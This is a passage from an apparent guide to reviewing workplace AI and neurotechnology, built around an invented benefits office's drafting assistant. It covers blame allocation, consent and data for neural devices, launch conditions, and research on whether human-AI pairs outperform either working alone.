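Her article is about how the press and the public assign blame, mainly in the United States, and doesn't examine legal liability. A few famous accidents also can't show how often operators are unfairly blamed. An operator can be partly at fault and still receive too much of the blame. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, its safety driver had been looking down, but the software had also misidentified the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's own automatic braking. Reviewers should therefore compare how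 much blame a person would receive with how much of the harm she could have prevented.

They can do this before launch by imagining likely errors and asking who could have stopped them. In the invented office, the caseworker's signature would be on every letter in this table:

| Error in a signed letter | Could she have noticed? | Could she have corrected it? | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|---|---|
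| It applies a rule that changed last week | Only if someone told her | Yes, once she knew | The team that updates the rules |
| It overlooks a payslip in the file | Yes, with enough time | Yes | The caseworker, or managers if she had too little time |
| It contains a refusal she thought was wrong | Yes | Yes, but she would have missed her target | Managers |
| The software altered a sum after she signed | No | No | The provider and the product team |

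If the office's rules make the signer answerable for everything in the letter, her job is a moral crumple zone, meaning that she takes the blame for errors she has little control over. Reviewers should not approve the tool until the office changes the rules or gives her more control over the letter.

Managers might object that caseworkers will check less carefully if they can blame the software. That is a good reason to hold a caseworker responsible for overlooking a payslip she had time to open, but not for a sum that changed after she signed.

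### Devices worn on or in the body

Suppose the invented office offered caseworkers a headband that measures brain activity and signals when they are getting tired. All the earlier questions would still apply, but reviewers would also need to ask about the body and the data collected from it.

**Can the augmentation be reversed?** A caseworker can take off a headband, but removing an implant requires surgery. Erden and Brey place irreversible and internal devices in a higher risk category, along with those that need updates. They advise against developing irreversible or internal enhancements for workplaces, schools or the armed forces, where people may not feel free to refuse. Reviewers should ask for the removal procedure and for evidence of how people fare after removal.

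A ban on every implant at work would go too far. UNESCO's national commissions note that brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain signals into commands, could help people with motor or speech impairments return to work. Erden and Brey's warning is about enhancement rather than treatment, but the line between the two is not always clear. In an example from Kühler and colleagues, the same antidepressant may treat one person's depression and enhance a healthy person's mood.

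**Who will support the device in ten years?** People who benefit from an experimental implant can lose the use of it once the trial ends. According to *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*, insurers may refuse to pay for maintenance, and manufacturers may stop making parts or go out of business. *Proceedings of the 12th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* defines device abandonment as including failure to take reasonable responsibility for medical, technical or financial support during the device's labelled lifetime.

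van Stuijvenberg, Bassil and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Guidance for Investigational Implantable Neural Device Studies*, recommend a designated contact for people who keep an implant after a study. They also want researchers to revisit consent during the study, because participants may forget what they heard about maintenance or removal, or change their minds. *To Explant or not to Explant Neural Implants* describes a Dutch ethics committee that asked for continued access at no cost to participants in a brain-computer interface trial. However, *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* cautions that research on such duties does not establish a universal legal rule. Reviewers should therefore insist on a written commitment, with money set aside for maintenance and removal, and stop the project if nobody will provide it.

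Reviewers should also read the software licence to see whether the supplier could switch the device off. Erden and Brey warn that licensed software could become inseparable from the person who depends on it.

**What happens to people who say no?** Hereth and colleagues point out that pressure can be strong without amounting to coercion. Soldiers who decline an enhancement may fear for their promotion or may appear disloyal. These concerns come from an exercise in which experts predicted future problems, so they are a reason to check for pressure but don't show how much there is. *Neuroenhancements in the Military* reports a survey of military officers, who disagreed about whether soldiers may refuse enhancement pills supplied by the military. The officers gave more support to a right to refuse experimental research.

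UNESCO's Recommendation asks states to make neurotechnology at work strictly voluntary, with each worker opting in individually and having the right to opt out at any time. In the invented office, reviewers could interview people who declined the headband and later compare their shifts and promotions with their colleagues'. If refusing could lose someone a job or a promotion, the office should not offer the headband.

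**Where do the data go?** The Recommendation also calls on states to stop employers from using neural data outside working hours or for purposes that workers haven't agreed to. Sharing the data outside the business would require workers' explicit approval and a legal basis. A technician can check what the headband transmits. The safest version would process the signals on the device, vibrate when the wearer tires and send nothing to the office. One that sent managers a daily fatigue score for each caseworker should fail the review unless the caseworkers had freely agreed to it.

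**Who else could use it?** An army might want to use the same headband to manage exhausted soldiers. Erden and Brey treat such dual use as a separate issue that a complete assessment must also cover. *The ethics of AI-assisted warfighter enhancement research and experimentation* (Moreno, Gross and colleagues, 2022) raises concerns about health risks, threats to soldiers' cognitive liberty and obstacles to their return to civilian life. Experts surveyed for *Enhancing Soldiers for Future Warfare* found a military technology less acceptable the more they regarded it as an enhancement.

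Reviewers should ask who funds the device, who may buy it and what the licence allows. They can require a new review before any military sale, though they can't prevent every later use. They should refuse approval if the developer won't disclose its funders or intended buyers.

### When the answers conflict

Letting caseworkers disagree with the assistant can make decisions less consistent. Two claimants with the same earnings may get different results because one caseworker accepted the draft and another changed it. Forcing both to accept the draft would remove the difference, but any error in the draft would then affect both claimants. The invented office could let caseworkers depart from drafts and ask them for a one-line reason. A small group could compare these reasons each month. If many caseworkers make the same change, the assistant probably needs correcting. If only one does, her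 colleagues should discuss the cases with her before anyone assumes she is mistaken.

Consent can also conflict with an employer's right to direct work. Employers normally choose the software their staff use, and an office where each caseworker could reject the claims database would not function. UNESCO's standard of strictly voluntary use makes sense for a device that reads the brain but would be excessive for a drafting assistant. The more a tool affects someone's body or reveals her mental state, the more the decision to use it should be hers. For a drafting assistant, the employer need only consult the staff and protect each caseworker's right to change a draft.

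Safety complicates consent, because a lorry driver who declines a fatigue monitor may endanger other people. UNESCO's national commissions recognise that such monitors could improve safety. Before making a monitor compulsory, an employer should try shorter shifts and longer breaks, which reduce fatigue without collecting brain data. Consent is also weaker when the person asking for it pays the worker's wages. The Recommendation therefore requires employers to decide jointly with workers and their representatives, as well as to ask each worker for consent.

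### Reviewing the drafting assistant

In their proposal, the managers of the invented office promise shorter waits and a cut from 72 caseworkers to 24. Reviewers see from the office's records that most of the wait is for payslips, so they ask the managers to restate the purpose as saving staff time. Deciding a claim by hand takes 30 minutes. Better letter templates save four minutes in a short trial, and the provider claims the assistant will save ten. Reviewers allow a pilot of 50 claims a day for four weeks, with extra claims from people with irregular earnings so that auditors can check 300 in each group.

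| Question | What the reviewers find | Condition for launch |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The assistant saves ten minutes a claim | None |
| Division of tasks | Some caseworkers read only the summary | Show the documents before the draft, and no summary |
| Freedom to disagree | A careful check takes 20 minutes, but the staffing plan allows ten | Enough staff for 20 minutes, and no daily targets |
| Monitoring | Line managers can see each person's review times | Figures for whole teams only |
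| Explanation and appeal | Eight of ten claimants understand the letter, but none knows that software drafted it | Add a notice, and send appeals to a different caseworker |
| Fairness | 2% of decisions are wrong for regular earnings and 7% for irregular, against 3% for both by hand | No drafts for irregular earnings |
| Working without the tool | Staff clear the urgent claims in a drill | Everyone regularly decides claims by hand |
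| Blame | The signer answers for the whole letter | She answers only for what she could check |

The fairness result changes the staffing. If 200 of the day's 1,000 claims involve irregular earnings, caseworkers need 30 minutes for each of those and 20 minutes for each of the other 800. That comes to about 367 hours a day, or 53 caseworkers. The managers object that they would save 19 posts instead of 48. The reviewers reply that the larger saving depended on checks too short to find errors. The 200 claims also give everyone regular practice without the assistant, so meeting that condition takes no extra staff time.

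The reviewers approve the assistant for claims with regular earnings, subject to these conditions. The first scheduled review will take place one month after launch. Whatever the schedule, the office must return if:

- the provider changes the model;
- managers want to use the assistant for irregular earnings or any other new purpose;
- the number of caseworkers falls below 53, or the average time per draft falls below 20 minutes;
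- anyone asks to see an individual caseworker's figures;
- more than 5% of audited decisions in any group are wrong;
- appeals reveal the same error in three or more letters.

If the office misses a scheduled review or fails to report one of these events, the approval lapses and caseworkers go back to drafting by hand.

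## Testing whether people and AI do better together

A review needs evidence of how well a caseworker and her drafting assistant decide together, and what that evidence shows depends on what the pair is compared with. The managers of the invented benefits office could claim that the pair decides better than a caseworker alone, or that it decides better than either the caseworker or the assistant alone, which is much harder to achieve. A pilot that tests only the easier claim can make a poor arrangement look successful.

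### One set of claims, two comparisons

Suppose the invented office collects 1,000 of its harder claims, and auditors work out the right answer to each. A caseworker working alone gets 850 right. The assistant's drafts are right on 900 if nobody changes them. Working with the drafts, the caseworker wrongly overrides 45 of the 900 right ones and corrects 30 of the 100 wrong ones. Together they get 900 − 45 + 30 = 885 right.

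The pair therefore gets 35 more claims right than the caseworker alone, but 15 fewer than the assistant alone. For the pair to match the assistant, she would have to correct 45 errors instead of 30. In general, a person and a tool together beat the tool alone only if the person corrects more errors than they introduce by overriding correct answers.

Outperforming the tool alone gets harder as the tool improves, because the person has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. If the tool is right on a proportion *a* of claims, and the person overrides wrong drafts at rate *c* and right drafts at rate *w*, the pair beats the tool when *c*/*w* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). The person must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong draft as a right one if the tool is right 90% of the time, and more than 19 times as likely if it is right 95% of the time. The caseworker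 in the example overrides 30% of wrong drafts and 5% of right ones, so she is only six times as likely to override a wrong draft.

Telling her to be more sceptical might not help, even though missing 70 of the assistant's errors looks like automation bias. If she overrode twice as many wrong drafts and twice as many right ones, she would correct 60 errors but spoil 90 right answers, and the pair's total would fall to 870. She needs to get better at telling right drafts from wrong ones.

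Reviewers need both comparisons because they inform different decisions. If the law requires a person to decide, the realistic alternative to the pair is a caseworker without the tool, and the pair's 885 is better than the caseworker's 850. The comparison with the assistant alone shows how much the caseworker's changes raise or lower accuracy. A loss doesn't by itself justify letting the assistant decide alone, because the count treats a payment that arrives a day late and a wrongly refused income as one error each, and doesn't measure whether anyone listened to the claimant.

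### What 106 experiments found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well AI did alone, and how well they did together. In the paper, "human augmentation" means that people and AI together did better than people alone, and "human–AI synergy" means that they did better than either alone.

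The differences are measured with Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two average scores by the typical spread of individual scores and adjusts for small samples. On average, the pairs did better than people alone, with *g* = 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, the average pair would outscore about 74% of people working alone. But the pairs did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, with *g* = −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07).

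The results varied with the task. Human-AI pairs did worse than the better partner alone when people chose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27). For open-ended work, such as creating a text or an image, the estimate was positive (0.19), but it came from only 34 results and could be due to chance. The invented drafting assistant helps with both kinds of work, since a decision letter contains a choice about entitlement and an explanation of it. Caseworkers might therefore improve the assistant's wording while making its decisions less accurate.

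When people outperformed the AI, the pair did better than either alone (0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the pair did much worse than the AI alone (−0.54). One set of experiments in the analysis used AI that was 73% accurate on each task. People classifying bird images were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, which fits these results.

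### What newer studies show

Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. The same researchers have since built a system in which AI agents find, read and combine studies of generative AI, with little human involvement. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports the system's results as of 26 October 2026, from 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier set. Human–AI pairs again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

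The negative result is based on much less evidence than the positive one. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, about 9%, came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. Removing eight unusual experiments shrinks the shortfall to −0.20, but it remains statistically significant. The estimated gain over people alone may be too high, because smaller experiments reported larger effects, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

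Automating the review also adds uncertainty. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a model from a different developer rechecked another 30. That model agreed with 83% of the decisions on which full papers to include and found no wrong numbers in the results it checked. These results are encouraging, but the checks were small, and different models can miss the same errors. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed work, and peer review takes time, so many of the experiments probably used models that their developers have since replaced.

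Even so, two largely separate sets of studies found a similar pattern, which is good evidence that better models do not automatically produce better teams. One possible reason is that a stronger tool makes fewer errors for a person to correct by overriding it.

The newer analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. In the invented office, the assistant could extract dates and sums from payslips while the caseworker judged whether a claimant's account was credible. But Vaccaro and colleagues treat the benefit of dividing work as a hypothesis to test in further experiments, because the studies that divided it may have differed from the rest in other ways.

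### Learning when to trust the tool

The experiments may make pairs look worse than they would be after months of practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the studies from the 2024 analysis. In a typical study, people worked through about 30 cases in a single session, without practice and without being told which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included such feedback.

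Feedback appeared to matter most when the AI also explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, pairs did clearly worse than the better partner alone (*g* = −0.31). With both, the estimate was positive (0.30), but it came from only 24 results and its interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. An explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive, and feedback lets people learn which explanations to trust. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took fluent writing or citations as a sign that an AI's answer was accurate.

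None of the studies varied feedback on purpose, so the difference could have another cause. Feedback is still worth testing because it is easy to provide. A caseworker in the invented office normally discovers a mistake only if a claimant appeals, perhaps months later. Auditors could instead show her ten checked claims a week, including correct drafts she had changed.

### Colonoscopy with and without AI

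Medicine offers evidence from real work over longer periods. During a colonoscopy, AI can mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. A common measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that may become cancer). In a Danish trial with 795 patients, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, the rate was 59.1% with AI and 46.6% without. This is evidence that the pair beats the doctor alone, but the trial can't show whether the pair beats AI alone, because AI does not perform colonoscopies.

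Doctors who get used to AI assistance may become worse at working without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days and not others (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). In examinations without AI, the detection rate fell from 28.4% in the three months before its introduction to 22.4% in the three months after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

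The detection rate was 25.3% in examinations with AI and 22.4% on days without it, so the tool seems to help, but the rate with AI is still below the original 28.4%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because the doctors in the comparison group had also been using it.

The study was observational, so other changes could explain the drop. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and the heavier workload could have made doctors less careful. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex but had no data on how long doctors spent looking. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI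 may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioned against concluding that AI alone had caused the effect. A later review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who had used AI in colonoscopies (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

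| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors showed a statistically significant improvement with AI. Once the analysis adjusted for differences between individual doctors, their later rate was about the same as before, with no clear sign that they had lost skill or learned from the tool. For the experienced doctors, the results don't rule out a fall of about five percentage points.

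The two studies are compatible because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once people work without the tool again. This would be reassuring for an office that plans to remove its assistant, but less so for one that uses it every day and has to manage during an outage.

### Screening for breast cancer

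The strongest evidence that AI can support specialists comes from MASAI, a large randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden. In the AI-supported group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist normally read the lower-risk mammograms and two read the highest-risk ones. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual. Screening detected more cancers in the AI-supported group, and its radiologists had far fewer images to read. Follow-up results showed that cancers emerging between screening rounds were no more common in that group, which suggests that the lighter workload did not lead to more missed cancers.

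MASAI compared two ways of organising radiologists' work and had no group in which AI read the images alone. It therefore shows that AI-supported screening can match or beat standard practice, but not that radiologists working with AI do better than AI alone. Part of the benefit may come from how the trial divided the work, because the AI directed radiologists' attention to the images most likely to need it.

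### Can a person make a flawed tool safe?

An overseer can improve average accuracy and still let unfair decisions through. In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, professionals making hiring and lending decisions received recommendations from either an AI system that discriminated or one designed to be fair. They were about as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one.

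This is a serious problem for an organisation that relies on its staff to filter out bias, because discrimination is rarely visible in a single case. An auditor who compares 600 decisions might notice discrimination that a caseworker in the invented office, who sees 20 claims a day, may never notice.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues more broadly that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies expect of them. He says the policies then legitimise flawed tools, because an agency can point to the person overseeing a tool instead of fixing it or deciding not to use it. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that their proposed oversight works, before they adopt the algorithm.

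People do sometimes correct AI, as the bird experiment showed, which weakens any claim that oversight always fails. But an agency that has never tested its own staff can't rely on that result. In the two meta-analyses, people on average made decisions worse when the tool was better than they were, which supports Green on the most relevant point.

Another reply is that a caseworker does more than correct errors. She can hear facts that are missing from the file, explain a refusal and take responsibility for it. Removing her because she lowers accuracy by 1.5 percentage points could leave claimants with nobody to talk to. This is a good reason to keep her, but her presence isn't evidence that the assistant is safe.

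A small agency that can't afford to run its own experiments could share a test with other agencies that use the same tool, or start with fewer claims. Mitchell and colleagues, who cite Green, note that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but rarely address whether they realistically can. An agency that can't afford even a shared or smaller test should use the tool only where mistakes do little harm.

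### A pilot for the drafting assistant

The invented office can test both claims on the same cases. It first divides its 72 caseworkers at random into two groups of 36, one that uses the assistant and one that works entirely by hand. Keeping the groups separate avoids the problem in the Polish study, where the same people worked with AI on some days and without it on others.

Each pilot claim then goes to one caseworker from each group, and the software saves the assistant's draft before anyone edits it. The office gets three answers per claim: one from a caseworker working by hand, one from the assistant alone and one from a caseworker using the assistant. Auditors work out the right answer without seeing these three. The claimant receives the decision made by hand, and the office corrects it if the auditors disagree.

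The reviewers allowed a pilot of 50 claims a day for four weeks, which would be too short for this comparison. It would cover 1,000 claims, and if the results matched the example, the pair would get 15 fewer right than the assistant alone. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 32 fewer to 2 more, so the office couldn't be sure that the assistant was better alone. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 1.5 percentage points, the office would need about 2,600 claims, which would take just over ten weeks at 50 a day. The extra decisions and audits would take about 42 hours a day, or the time of six people.

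**Outcomes by group.** Suppose 200 of the 1,000 claims in the example involve irregular earnings:

| Claims | By hand | Assistant alone | Wrong overrides | Corrections | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular earnings (800) | 690 right | 740 right | 35 | 28 | 733 right |
| Irregular earnings (200) | 160 right | 160 right | 10 | 2 | 152 right |
| All (1,000) | 850 right | 900 right | 45 | 30 | 885 right |

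Caseworkers and the assistant together make 35 more correct decisions overall but eight fewer for people with irregular earnings, because caseworkers catch only two of the assistant's 40 errors in that group. The office should also count wrongful refusals separately from overpayments and record how long each claimant waits.

**Unaided skill tests.** With 36 people sharing 50 claims a day, each person in the pilot would see only one or two drafts a day, too few to weaken their skills. If the pilot goes well, the office could launch in stages. For three months, one group would use the assistant for all its suitable claims while the other continued by hand. Everyone would decide 18 test claims unaided before the launch and another 18 at the end. With 648 results from each group, the office would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 85% and 79% of claims decided correctly,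 or somewhat less if caseworkers differ widely in ability. Some of the assisted group could then work by hand for a month and take the test again. If their results recovered, the loss would be temporary, as Pedersen and colleagues suspect.

The office should set a stopping rule before it sees any results, because managers who want the assistant will find reasons to continue. For each group of claimants, auditors could look at claims that an assisted and an unassisted caseworker both decided and only one got right. If the assisted caseworker was wrong in at least 15 of the first 20, the office would stop using drafts for that group. If the assistant made no difference, this would happen by chance about 2% of the time. If assisted caseworkers were wrong in these claims three times as often as unassisted ones, it would happen about 62% of the time.

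With ten irregular-earnings claims a day, 20 such disagreements might take about two weeks to appear. Repeating the check on six batches would raise the chance of a false alarm to about 12%. This is acceptable because, after stopping, caseworkers would just go back to writing those decisions themselves. Assisted decisions start to reach claimants during the staged launch, so the office should keep giving 50 claims a day to both groups and apply the same rule.
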